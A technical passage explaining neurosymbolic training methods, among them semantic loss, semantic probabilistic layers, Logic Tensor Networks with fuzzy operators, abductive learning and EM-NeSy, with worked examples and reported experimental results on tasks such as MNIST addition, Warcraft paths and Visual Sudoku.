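The penalty's gradient has the same form as DeepProbLog's. It moves each output's logit by the probability the layer would give minus the raw probability. In the example, this is 0.482 − 0.6 = −0.118 for A and B, and −0.064 for C, so the penalty lowers all three logits and leaves A and B tied. If the network gave one of A and B a higher probability than the other, the penalty would widen the difference, as DeepProbLog does.

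The penalty requires no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 100 labelled digits, the remaining training images unlabelled, and the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Adding the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on indecision reached 96.3%, and ladder networks, a specialised method of the time, reached 98.9%. On a similar dataset of clothing photographs, also with 100 labels, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%, ahead of ladder networks at 81.5%. When every image was labelled, it made no real difference on either dataset, because a network that fits its labels already obeys the rule. These results are from 2017 and no longer reflect the state of the art in image recognition.

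### Routes, rankings and maps

The rule helps more when a valid answer is hard to find. Xu and colleagues used two such tasks. In one, the network receives a four-by-four grid with some connections removed and must mark the shortest route between two points. In the other, it receives a person's ranking of six types of sushi and must predict how the same person ranks four more. Ahmed and colleagues repeated both experiments with their layer and added a third, in which the network receives a map from the computer game Warcraft II, divided into 12 × 12 squares, and must mark the minimum-weight path from corner to corner.

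The table gives Ahmed and colleagues' results. In each cell, the left figure is the share of test cases where the whole answer was correct, and the right figure is the share where it obeyed the rule.

| Task | No rule | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | 5.6% / 7.0% | 28.5% / 75.2% | 37.6% / 100% |
| Sushi rankings | 1.0% / 2.7% | 15.0% / 69.8% | 20.8% / 100% |
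| Warcraft paths | 55.0% / 56.9% | 59.4% / 61.2% | 78.2% / 100% |

(Xu and colleagues had reported lower rates of rule-obeying outputs for their own method, 69.9% on routes and 55.3% on rankings.)

On the grid, the penalty raised the share of valid routes by 68 percentage points but the share of correct ones by only 23. The network mostly learned to produce a valid route, but often the wrong one. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%, though this measure is a poor guide to whole routes. On the Warcraft maps, the network without a rule got 97.7% of the individual squares right, yet 43% of its paths were invalid. A later variant of the semantic loss, which also penalizes uncertainty among the allowed answers, raised the share of valid outputs to 91.6% on routes and 96.0% on rankings, but it still couldn't guarantee a valid output.

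Besides guaranteeing that outputs obey the rules, the semantic probabilistic layer can improve accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with HMCNN, an earlier network for hierarchies of categories that makes the same guarantee. On 11 of 12 datasets, the layer got the complete answer right significantly more often, for example 58.7% of the time against 48.2% on images of microalgae. Since both methods always obey the rules, the gain must come from something else, probably the richer distribution q.

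### Using the rule only at test time

These comparisons don't show whether the layer helps by changing what the network learns or by correcting its answers afterwards. Ledaguenel and colleagues separated the two by training a network in the ordinary way and adding the rule only at test time. If the rule is correct, this never turns a right answer into a wrong one, because a right answer that was the most probable of all assignments is also the most probable of the allowed ones. It can also take much less computation, because training with the penalty or the layer requires counting, whereas test-time use only requires finding the most probable allowed assignment, which is often easier.

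The experiments compared the methods on MNIST and on two collections of photographs with hierarchical categories, using networks of many sizes. Both methods that applied the rule at test time clearly outperformed the penalty and the plain network. Their advantage shrank as the networks grew but didn't vanish. Training with the layer sped up early learning, but by the end it did only slightly better than adding the rule after training. Every output was annotated, so the experiments measure how useful a rule is for correcting answers but don't test the learning of hidden concepts.

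Newer evidence points the same way. Konathala and colleagues, whose system CASPER adjusts a network's predictions until they satisfy the rule, ran the Warcraft task in 2026 with their layer switched on in training, at test time or in both:

| Where the rule applies | Cheapest path found | Valid path |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Training only | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Test time only | 78.3% | 100% |
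| Both | 78.7% | 100% |

A network trained with CASPER's layer did no better than the plain network once the layer was removed. The arithmetic above would lead one to expect this, although CASPER corrects predictions by a different formula. Its developers also found that the layer blocks part of the training signal on its way back to the network. To restore it, they combined the layer with a penalty on the distance between the raw and corrected predictions, which raised the share of minimum-cost paths from 77.5% to 78.7%.

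In the same study, the semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example even on 12 × 12 maps, although Ahmed and colleagues had solved maps of that size in 2022. Konathala and colleagues encoded a path as a step-by-step walk that may revisit squares, and this encoding may have contributed as much to the timeout as the layer did. On 30 × 30 maps, CASPER was the only method that always produced valid paths, but only 12.1% of them were optimal. The plain network found the optimal path in 5.1% of cases.

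### Predicting concepts and a label with one network

In the examples so far, every output was annotated, and the rule only specified which combinations are possible. For a network to learn hidden concepts, the formula has to connect them to a label. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) gives a small example with pictures of traffic lights. The network estimates whether the red and green lamps are on, and the label indicates only whether the picture obeys the rule "at most one lamp is on". If the network gives each lamp a probability of 0.6 of being on, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The loss is −ln 0.64 = 0.45 if the label is "yes" and −ln 0.36 = 1.02 if it is "no". Because the lamps have no annotations, the network learns about them only through the formula.

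Marconato and colleagues describe the general version, in which one network outputs both the concepts and the label. Its training loss is

label loss + μ × SL, where SL = −ln Σ p(c | x),

and the sum runs over all concept combinations c that agree with the observed label under K. The number μ sets the weight of the rule. For the car in the first section, the penalty is −ln 0.92 = 0.08 if the label is "stop" and −ln 0.08 = 2.53 if it is "go".

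This penalty is the same expression as DeepProbLog's loss. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) uses "semantic loss" for the objective that DeepProbLog and its successors minimise, so in this literature the term can refer to either method. DeepProbLog computes the label from the concepts, whereas the semantic-loss predictor has separate label outputs that learn from the ordinary label loss. The penalty acts only on the concept outputs and on any layers they share with the label outputs.

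After training, nothing forces the concepts and the label to agree. The network can give a red light a probability of 0.9 and still answer "go". Its concepts also explain the answer less well, because the network doesn't compute the answer from them. Marra and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the symbolic part explicit, so that people can follow the step from concepts to answer at test time.

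### Do both constrain the extractor alike?

Marconato and colleagues state that, once training reaches the optimum, the semantic loss and probabilistic predictors such as DeepProbLog have the same effect on the concept extractor. In the car example, both losses reach zero only if the extractor puts all its probability on concept combinations that give the right label, and neither loss distinguishes between those combinations. Choosing one method over the other therefore does not help rule out reasoning shortcuts.

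However, the claim concerns only the set of best solutions, and a task with shortcuts has several. The weight μ and the layers that the concepts share with the label may affect which one training reaches, so two training runs could both reach optimal solutions but learn different concepts.

It also doesn't extend to the raw predictions under a layer that renormalises, as the example with 0.999, 0.9 and 0.1 showed. DeepProbLog's addition program avoids this problem because every pair of digits has exactly one sum, so no combination of concepts is forbidden and the normalising constant is always one. If K also excludes some combinations of concepts outright, such as a traffic light that is both red and green, a layer can reach the optimum while the network beneath it predicts one of those combinations.

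A network trained with the penalty can still break the rule on new data, even if the penalty was zero on the training images, whereas the layer enforces the rule on any input. Marra and colleagues accordingly distinguish encouraging compliance, which allows trade-offs, from enforcing it. The layer has to run the circuit for every prediction, while a network trained with the penalty can drop the circuit and be as fast and small as an ordinary one.

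Enforcing the rule can cause errors on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the network with outputs A, B and C receives an image that shows none of the three, and correctly gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001. "None" has a probability of 98%, but the rule forbids it, so the layer discards it and gives A and B 48% each. A plain network with a threshold would have turned nothing on, which is correct even though it breaks the rule.

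### When the rule is wrong

The rule is too strict for that image. A layer that enforces such a rule gives some correct answers zero probability, however clear the image is. If one of these answers is a training label, its loss is infinite, and training breaks down unless someone removes the example or repairs the rule. This failure at least exposes the mistake. If no training label breaks the rule, the mistake stays hidden until the correct answer for a new input is one the rule forbids.

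When the rule is a penalty, its weight determines how far it can pull predictions away from the labels. Suppose A and B are both true for some image, which the rule forbids. Minimising the label loss and the semantic loss together gives one output a probability of 1 and the other 1 / (1 + w), where w is the weight of the semantic loss. With a weight of 0.1, the lower probability is 0.91, and the network still classifies both correctly. With a weight of 1 it is 0.5, and with any larger weight the network predicts that one of the two true statements is false. A small weight limits the errors a bad rule can cause, but it also reduces the effect of a good rule.

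A rule that is too loose does less harm, because the network can still learn from the labels that the invalid outputs the layer permits are improbable. Bortolotti and colleagues observed both kinds of error in 2026 when they trained semantic probabilistic layers with rules that language models had written. On the Warcraft task, two of the language models wrote a rule that allowed 1.75 times as many outputs as the correct one. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.03 and 0.01.

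On a task about patterns of geometric shapes, one model's rule kept only 2% of the valid outputs, and the score fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Two other models wrote rules for the same task that were logically equivalent to the expert's, and the scores still fell by 0.05 and 0.04, so about half of the 0.11 drop may be ordinary variation between training runs. The remaining loss is small for a rule that excluded 98% of the valid outputs, presumably because the excluded outputs were rarely the correct ones for the test images.

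A bad rule is easiest to correct if the network never trained with it. Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that a system that applies the rule only at test time can switch to a new formula without retraining. Training with the semantic loss, by contrast, builds the old rule into the network's parameters. However, test-time correction needs a network that has already learned to predict its outputs, and hidden concepts have no annotations to learn from, so the rule has to be used in training for them.

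## Logic Tensor Networks: rules scored by fuzzy logic

DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer all add up the probabilities of satisfying assignments, which usually requires compiling the rule into a circuit. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) avoid this sum by turning the rule into an arithmetic expression using *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 (false) to 1 (true). *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) introduced the idea, and a longer 2020 paper with the same main title, by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, developed the version described here.

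### From a rule to a loss

The extractor's output for each concept serves as its degree of truth. For statements with degrees a and b, Badreddine and colleagues use these operators:

- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = a × b
- a or b = a + b − a × b
- a implies b = 1 − a + a × b

If every degree is 0 or 1, the fuzzy operators give the same results as ordinary logic. In the car example, with 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the pedestrian, "red light or pedestrian" scores 0.92, the same as in DeepProbLog. The whole rule K also scores 0.92 when the label is "stop", and it scores 0.08 when the label is "go".

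Training minimises one minus the average score:

loss = 1 − (1/N) Σ T(p(c | x), y)

Here N is the number of training examples and T is the arithmetic expression for K, with the observed label y filled in. Badreddine and colleagues usually replace the plain average with one that gives more weight to examples that violate the rule.

This loss corrects confident mistakes slowly. If an image labelled "stop" gets 0.01 for both concepts, K scores 0.02, but the gradient on each concept's logit is just 0.01. Taking the logarithm, as DeepProbLog does, raises the gradient to 0.49, about fifty times as large.

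LTN predicts a label in two steps. It first picks the most probable combination of concepts, then the label that gives K the highest score with those concepts. In the car example, it picks a red light and no pedestrian, then "stop". The result can differ from DeepProbLog's. If a red light and a pedestrian each have a probability of 0.4, DeepProbLog gives "stop" a probability of 0.64. LTN outputs "go", because the most probable single combination, at 0.36, is no red light and no pedestrian.

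### Three versions of "or"

The formulas above belong to *product logic*. Fuzzy logic has many other sets of formulas, which give the extractor different training signals. The table compares three of them on the car example. The gradient is the rate at which the score rises with each concept's degree.

| Logic | a or b | Score | Gradient, red light | Gradient, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
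| Gödel | the larger of a and b | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b, but at most 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Product logic raises the degrees of both concepts, but mainly that of the red light. Gödel logic raises only the higher degree, so if the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, the extractor gets no signal to raise the pedestrian's degree. Łukasiewicz logic already gives the rule a perfect score, so it provides no training signal. If the degrees were 0.5 and 0.2, Łukasiewicz logic would raise both at the same rate until the score was perfect, at 0.65 and 0.35.

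van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied these gradients for a large collection of operators. They show how Gödel logic can get stuck on the rule "(A or B) and (not A or C)". If A, B and C start at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, training raises A until it passes 0.5. The gradient then changes sign and pushes A back down, so A hovers around 0.5 although several assignments satisfy the rule completely. From random starting values, training found a complete solution 88.8% of the time.

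Product logic has a smoother gradient but its own bias. Badreddine and colleagues trained two freely adjustable truth degrees, A and B, on the rule "A or B", starting both at 0. All ten runs ended with both at 1, although the rule needs only one of them to be true. Someone who saw only these runs would conclude that the rule makes A true. Badreddine and colleagues therefore propose searching for a counterexample by lowering A while keeping the rule's score above a threshold. This found the solution with A false and B true. DeepProbLog's gradient also treats the two statements alike when they start out equal, so the bias isn't specific to fuzzy logic.

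### Equivalent rules with different scores

Product logic gives the exact probability of "red light or pedestrian" because the concepts are independent given the image and each occurs only once. Its formulas treat the two sides of every "and" and "or" as independent, which fails when a concept is repeated. If "red" has a degree of 0.5, "red or red" scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, although it means the same as "red" and has a probability of 0.5. The other logics make different errors:

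| Formula, with "red" at 0.5 | Probability | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red or red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| red or not red | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| red and not red | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

These errors affect training. "Red or not red" is always true, so it contains no information about any image. Yet under product logic, the gradient of its truth value with respect to the score for "red" is +0.8 when that score is 0.9 and −0.6 when it is 0.2. Training on this rule would therefore push the extractor's score toward 0 or 1, whichever is already closer.

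The same happens with rules that people might write in practice. "A red light, or no red light and a pedestrian" is equivalent to the car's original condition, and an exact count gives 0.92 for both. Product logic gives the longer version 0.902. It also cuts the pedestrian's gradient from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the red light's from 0.8 to 0.96. An engineer who rewrites a rule without changing its meaning can therefore change what the extractor learns, a problem the semantic loss doesn't have.

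### Adding digits with an average

For MNIST-Addition, the LTN rule states that for every pair of images there exist two digits that add up to the label, such that the first image shows one and the second image the other. LTN scores "there exists" with a *generalised mean* of the scores s of all n matching digit pairs:

exists = ((1/n) Σ sᵖ)^(1/p)

Engineers choose the exponent p. In the earlier example with the digits 0 to 2 and the label 2, the three matching pairs have probabilities of 0.06, 0.30 and 0.03, which DeepProbLog adds up to 0.39. LTN's score is 0.13 with p = 1, 0.18 with p = 2 and 0.25 with p = 6, and it approaches the largest of the three probabilities, 0.30, as p grows.

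With p = 1, the score is a third of DeepProbLog's sum, so this example pushes the extractor in the same direction. But the score can't exceed 1/3, even if the extractor assigns all its probability to the right pair. Raising p to 6 lifts that maximum to 0.83, but it also concentrates the gradient on the pair the extractor already ranks highest, and at the start of training that ranking is random. Badreddine and colleagues got poor results on two-digit numbers when they used p = 2 from the beginning. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 was the most promising approach.

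Even so, about one run in five got stuck in a local optimum at the start, so Badreddine and colleagues averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for each method they trained. LTN reached 98.0% accuracy on one-digit sums with 30,000 training pairs and 88.2% on two-digit sums with 1,500, compared with published figures of 97.2% and 87.2% for DeepProbLog. This is weak evidence that LTN is more accurate, because its averages exclude the worst runs and DeepProbLog's results come from its developers' paper. In 2024, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* still called for a proper empirical comparison of methods that train networks with logical rules.

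LTN was fast, however, taking 3.4 milliseconds to process 32 one-digit test examples, against 1.5 for a purely neural baseline. It also needed no compiled circuit. For a rule such as the car's, LTN does one small calculation for each "and", "or" or "not", no matter how many combinations of concepts are possible. This helps less with the addition rule, because LTN must still go through every matching combination of digits to evaluate "there exists", and two eight-digit numbers can have 100 million of them.

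*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the method to processes such as loan applications, using the same kinds of averages for "for all" and "there exists".

### Which operators train well

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on MNIST with labels for only 1% of the images. A network trained on those labels alone reached 95.2% accuracy. The unlabeled images contributed only through rules, for example that every digit has a partner with which it adds up to 9, and that such a pair must be 0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on.

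In one set of runs, they took every operator from the same logic. In another, they changed only "and" and "or", and kept a fixed mixture of other operators that had done well in early trials. The results depended heavily on the combination:

| Logic | All operators | Only "and" and "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.1% | 20.3% |
| Gödel | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.2% | 97.0% |

Łukasiewicz logic did no better than the baseline in the first column but came first in the second, because of its version of "for all". This has a nonzero gradient only if nearly every example already satisfies the rule. For n examples, this holds for one in n! possible sets of scores, or one in 3.6 million for ten examples. In the first column, the gradient was zero throughout training, so the rules had no effect. An "or" with few inputs loses its gradient much less often.

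Van Krieken and colleagues recommend scoring "for all" by adding up the logarithms of the scores. This turns product logic's score for the car's rule into DeepProbLog's loss, which removes the weak response to confident mistakes.

Fuzzy versions of "implies" create another difficulty. Suppose the rule is that all ravens are black, and the network classifies an object as a raven but not as black. Training can raise the object's score for "black" or lower its score for "raven". Most things in the world are neither ravens nor black, so lowering the "raven" score is usually right. In a related experiment on recognising whether two images show the same digit, product logic adjusted both sides of each implication. Of its corrections to the "if" part, 99% went in the right direction, compared with 72% for the "then" part. Gödel logic's standard implication changes only the "then" part. When van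 Krieken and colleagues added it to their mixture, only 5% of its corrections were right, and accuracy fell to 90.5%, below that of the network trained without rules.

Their best result was 98.0%, using the rules of both tasks and a mixture of operators from different logics. Such mixtures break even more of the usual logical laws, so how a rule is written matters more. The rules also raised training time from 35 minutes to almost two hours. These results date from 2020, and even then specialised methods did better with fewer labels. Research on the choice of operators continues. Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, report that a newer family, based on functions called uninorms, improved LTN's performance on a range of tasks.

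### Outputs that break the rules

A perfect fuzzy score doesn't always mean that the predicted concepts satisfy the rule. Suppose the car must stop for a red light, a pedestrian or an obstacle, and the extractor gives each a degree of 0.34. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds these to get 1.02 and caps the score at 1, so training on a "stop" label can't raise it further. But each concept is more likely absent than present, so the two-step procedure predicts "go". Product logic avoids this particular failure, because its "or" reaches 1 only if at least one input does.

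Changing the operators doesn't help if the most probable concepts contradict each other. Suppose K also includes the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, and the extractor gives each colour a probability of 0.6. LTN's first step selects both colours, so no label can satisfy K.

Marconato and colleagues point to fuzzy layers such as CCN+ (2024), which ensure that every output follows the rules. A layer can enforce a rule without summing over assignments. For example, to enforce "a red light implies stop", it can replace the score for "stop" with the larger of the scores for "stop" and "red light". If the system then treats every score above 0.5 as true, it can never output "red light" without "stop".

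Such a layer makes the outputs consistent with one another, but it can't detect whether the extractor has mistaken a pedestrian for a red light. The fuzzy loss can't detect this either, because K scores 1 for both concept combinations when the label is "stop". Marconato and colleagues showed formally in 2023 that reasoning shortcuts affect LTN as well as the probabilistic methods.

### Rules about many objects and about time

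LTN's rules can describe whole groups of objects and the relations between them. DeepProbLog's programs also contain variables, but each of their rules has the form "this holds if those hold", while LTN allows "for all" and "there exists" anywhere in a formula, as in "everyone has a friend".

LTN can also learn from rules and facts that contradict each other. Badreddine and colleagues gave it data on 14 people and rules including "smoking causes cancer" and "friends of smokers smoke". Two of the people smoked but didn't have cancer, so no assignment of truth values could satisfy every statement, and a method that treats them all as strict constraints would have none to count. Training LTN produced a compromise that slightly changed some of the given facts and only partly satisfied the rule about friends.

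Recent extensions of LTN can represent time. Rinaldi and Serafini's structural LTN (sLTN) lets rules refer to positions in a sequence or nodes in a graph. Their main example is a video in which a handwritten digit gradually appears. Under the rules, the first frame is incomplete and the last complete, a complete frame stays complete in the next one, and every complete frame shows the digit given by the video's label. The network has to learn what "complete" means from these rules, without annotations for individual frames. But the rules don't fully determine that meaning, because an extractor that classified every half-drawn digit as complete could satisfy them all if it could recognise the digit at that stage.

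*Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (Mota, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2026) combines rules about single frames with events that have a duration, such as a pass in football. Four numbers describe an event's degree of truth over time: when it starts to rise from 0, reaches 1, starts to fall and returns to 0. The network can learn these numbers, and a rule about the pass then needs checking only in the frames between the kick and the reception. The paper uses intervals partly because standard LTN had proved difficult to train with rules about individual points in time.

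## Abductive learning and EM-NeSy: rules that produce training targets

The designs described so far train the extractor by differentiating a score for the rule, so the inference layer has to be arithmetic with a usable gradient. Many reasoning programs don't have this form. In another group of designs, a reasoning program uses the rule to work out which concepts could have produced the label, and the extractor trains on those concepts as if a person had annotated them. Inferring a possible explanation from an observation is called *abduction*, and a concept value inferred this way is a *pseudo-label*. The gradient passes only through the neural network, so the reasoning program can be a logic interpreter, a SAT solver or a route planner. Marra and colleagues list the need for a differentiable symbolic component among the field's common misconceptions.

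### The abductive learning loop

Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed *abductive learning* in 2019. As *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes it, a training step works as follows:

1. The extractor predicts a value for every concept.
2. The reasoning program checks whether these values give the label under K. If they do, they stay as they are.
3. If they don't, the program lists every combination of concepts that gives the label, and selects the one closest to the prediction.
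4. The extractor trains on the result, then makes new predictions.

"Closest" can mean several things. Suppose again that only the digits 0, 1 and 2 exist, and that the extractor gives them the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for the first image and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for the second. This time the label is 3. The most probable digits are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the prediction needs a repair:

| Repair | Digits changed | Probability | Posterior, given the sum 3 |
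|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | one | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 45% |
| 2 and 1 | one | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 55% |

Both repairs change the same number of digits, so counting changes doesn't decide between them. The more probable repair is 2 and 1, and if it is chosen, the extractor trains on that pair as if it were certain. The extractor could instead train on both repairs, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so that the target for the first image is 45% "1" and 55% "2".

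The choice of target makes a large difference. If we treat the logits as freely adjustable and move each by the target minus the prediction, one step towards the single repair raises the share of 2 and 1 from 55% to 89%, while a step towards the weighted target raises it to only 57%. If the images show a 1 and a 2, the single repair has turned a slight preference for the wrong pair into a strong one.

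The check in step 2 can't catch a wrong prediction that fits the label. If the label is 2 and the images show a 0 and a 2, a prediction of 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, so the extractor trains on it unchanged.

The set of candidates also grows quickly as the numbers get longer. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* argues that choosing better among candidates isn't enough to make training stable, and that the method must also control how many there are.

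The first implementation, by Dai and colleagues, interpreted handwritten equations. *Handling Noisy Labels via One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning* (2020) adapts the idea to medicine, using a single round of reasoning to handle unreliable annotations of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in microscope images.

### EM-NeSy: the posterior as a target

In June 2026, Seibt and colleagues turned the weighted version into a general training method, EM-NeSy. It is based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm from 1977 for models with hidden variables. In the expectation step, the reasoning program computes the posterior ℓ(c) of each concept combination c. In the maximisation step, the network takes an ordinary supervised training step with ℓ as its fixed target:

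loss = −Σ ℓ(c) ln p(c | x)

If the posterior is exact, this step is the same as DeepProbLog's. The proof relies on the fact that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇p = p × ∇ ln p. Write p(y | c) for the inference layer's output, which is 1 if the concepts c give the label y and 0 otherwise. Then

∇ ln p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) ∇p(c | x) / p(y | x)

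= Σ [p(y | c) p(c | x) / p(y | x)] ∇ ln p(c | x)

= Σ ℓ(c) ∇ ln p(c | x).

The expression in square brackets is the posterior, by Bayes' rule. The last line is the gradient of EM-NeSy's loss with the sign reversed, because training treats ℓ as a constant. In the label-3 example, the two losses have different values, 1.11 for DeepProbLog and 1.80 for EM-NeSy, but the same gradient, so they change the extractor in the same way. The posterior is out of date once the extractor changes. Reusing it for several small steps saves computation, but only the first step follows the exact gradient.

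EM-NeSy offers little advantage when the rule compiles into a small circuit, since the backward pass through the circuit already gives the posteriors. It helps with methods that reach their answer through many rounds of calculation, such as belief propagation, because backpropagation would have to go back through every round. The experiment on long sums described earlier compared both ways of training under exact inference. The last column shows a variant that trains only on the most probable explanation:

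| Digits per number | Backpropagation | Posterior as target | Most probable explanation as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.2%, 2.2 min | 92.5%, 1.3 min | 33.4%, 1.3 min |
| 15 | 72.8%, 7.9 min | 74.9%, 2.0 min | 30.4%, 2.4 min |
| 100 | 11.6%, 36.3 min | 9.2%, 8.5 min | 0.0%, 13.1 min |

As the proof predicts, the first two methods are about equally accurate. At 100 digits, EM-NeSy's accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs, so the 2.4-point gap there means little.

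The last column shows the harm done by committing to a single repair in every training example. On four-digit numbers, accuracy also varied by 33 points between runs, and Seibt and colleagues report that training often got stuck in poor solutions. These results suggest that starting with an inaccurate classifier is risky for a method that keeps only one explanation, although *A rule-general abductive learning by rough sets* (2023) states that the initial classifier in abductive learning doesn't need to be accurate.

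### What approximate inference changes

EM-NeSy accepts any program that estimates the posterior. But if the estimate is wrong, the targets are wrong too, and training no longer follows the gradient of the label's probability.

Seibt and colleagues tested this on Visual Sudoku, where the input is a grid of handwritten digits and the label is whether the grid is a valid Sudoku. Belief propagation is only approximate here because every cell shares constraints with many others. It still worked well on 4 × 4 grids but failed on 9 × 9 grids. On the 4 × 4 grids, it reached 89.7% accuracy after 21 minutes of training, compared with 87.8% after 38 minutes for backpropagation.

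They also tried sampling. A randomly drawn grid is almost never valid, so their method keeps invalid grids and weights each sampled digit by the share of its constraints that it satisfies. This reached 86.3% accuracy on small grids in 1.4 minutes and 53.3% on large ones in 8 minutes. A-NeSI, which replaces inference with a trained network, reached 59.2% on large grids in 73 minutes. Guessing would get 50% because half of the test puzzles are valid, so neither method had learned much about the large grids.

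The last test was the Warcraft route task, this time with hidden concepts. The network estimates the terrain type of each square, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method with no useful gradient, computes the shortest weighted path. The sampling method favours terrain types whose path agrees with the correct one at that square. On 12 × 12 maps, it reached 98.8% accuracy after 7 minutes of training, while A-NeSI, whose published accuracy is 99.0%, took more than seven hours. On 30 × 30 maps, the sampling method averaged 69.6% accuracy and varied by 36 points between runs.

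I-MLE, an older method, was much more reliable on the large maps. It reached 93.4%, with a variation of less than one point, but took 228 minutes instead of 8. I-MLE runs the solver on randomly perturbed versions of the network's scores and uses the differences between the solutions in place of a gradient.

### How training settles on one explanation

Training on exact posteriors avoids committing abruptly to one explanation, but it may still settle on the wrong one. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, analyse abductive learning with posterior targets and show that each update is proportional to the gradient of the semantic loss, so their results are also relevant to the probabilistic methods.

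They prove that training passes a point after which each image's most probable digit can no longer change, whether it is right or wrong. In the label-3 example, switching from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2 requires the first image's most probable digit to change. At the switch, two digits are tied at no more than 50% each, so the probability of the label is at most one half. With small enough steps, training never lowers that probability, so no switch can happen once it exceeds one half.

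For a whole training set, the relevant probability is that of getting every label right at once. The proof assumes that any two explanations differ in at least two concepts, that the posteriors are exact, that each update uses all the training data, and that only the network's last layer is trained.

Gao and Jiang tested this with photographs of birds and cats from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They divided 24 photographs into six groups of four and labelled each group only with its number of cats. There are 9,216 ways to classify the photographs that match these counts. All 96 training runs matched every count, but 93 misclassified at least one animal. Runs that started from the same parameters but adjusted them at different relative speeds disagreed on a median of 10 of the 24 photographs. After the joint probability had passed one half, Gao and Jiang tried 288 times to change the classifications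 by altering the updates, and none of the attempts succeeded.

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, had a similar effect when they trained a whole network on 1,024 photographs. In 28 cases, training the same initial network with two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam, produced two networks that matched all the counts but named a median of 90 photographs differently. For each additional percentage point of training photographs that a model misnamed, its accuracy on new photographs fell about one point further behind that of a model trained on the correct names.

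Training can fail even when only one explanation fits all the labels. In another experiment, each example was a pair of photographs labeled with the number of cats. A count of 0 or 2 identifies both animals, but a count of 1 doesn't indicate which one is the cat. Every photograph appeared in one informative pair and eight ambiguous ones, so only the correct names satisfied all the counts. When the ambiguous pairs made up 90% of the loss, all 96 runs learned the correct names. At 98%, 25 runs classified every cat as a bird and every bird as a cat. The posterior for an ambiguous pair depends on the extractor's current predictions, so once the extractor favored the wrong names, most of its training targets reinforced the error.

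### Rules that make some concepts harder to learn

A rule can also provide much better targets for some concepts than for others. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024), in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, study this with pairs of handwritten digits whose label is the larger of the two. (The final version appeared in 2025 as *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning*.) If the label is 0, both digits must be 0. If it is 9, at least one digit is a 9, but the other could be any digit.

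Despite this, zeros were the hardest digit to learn in the experiments. If all ten digits are equally common, the label is 0 in only one pair out of 100 and 9 in 19 out of 100. An image of a 9 always comes with the label 9, whereas an image of a 0 comes with the label 0 only one time in ten. If all ten *labels* are equally common instead, the order reverses and zeros should be the easiest. About 32% of the images must then show a 0 and only 5% a 9.

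Wang and colleagues turned this into a bound for each digit. Write rᵢ for the frequency of digit i, and H(i→i′) for the probability that the extractor reads an i as an i′. The share of wrong labels is then

label error = Σ rᵢ rⱼ Σ H(i→i′) H(j→j′),

where the inner sum covers the readings that change the maximum. For a given label error, a numerical search over all possible values of H finds the highest error rate that each digit could have. This assumes that the chance of a misreading depends only on the true digit.

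The bounds can differ a lot. Suppose all digits are equally common and the extractor reads every 0 as a 1 but makes no other mistakes. Only the pair 0 and 0 gets the wrong label, so the label error is 1% even though the extractor gets every zero wrong. If its only mistake were reading some nines as eights, a label error of 1% would mean it misread just 5.5% of them. An earlier bound that doesn't distinguish between digits allows up to 95% of all digits to be wrong at this label error.

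To fix this, Wang and colleagues adjust the pseudo-labels so that each digit appears about as often as it does in the data. They estimate these frequencies, which aren't given in training, from the labels. For example, the label 0 has probability r₀², where r₀ is the frequency of the digit 0, so if 1% of labels are 0, about 10% of digits are. For each batch of examples, they then solve an optimisation problem to find pseudo-labels that stay close to the extractor's predictions, agree with every label and roughly match the estimated frequencies. An extractor that never predicts 0 would still get some zeros as targets.

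They compared this with training on the semantic loss, using 3,000 examples for each of the digit tasks. They also used 10,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled with the narrowest category that covers both objects, such as "land animal" for a cat and a horse:

| Task | Semantic loss | Adjusted pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of three digits | 84.2% | 96.1% |
| Largest of four digits | 73.8% | 78.3% |
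| Largest of five digits | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Common category | 69.8% | 80.2% |

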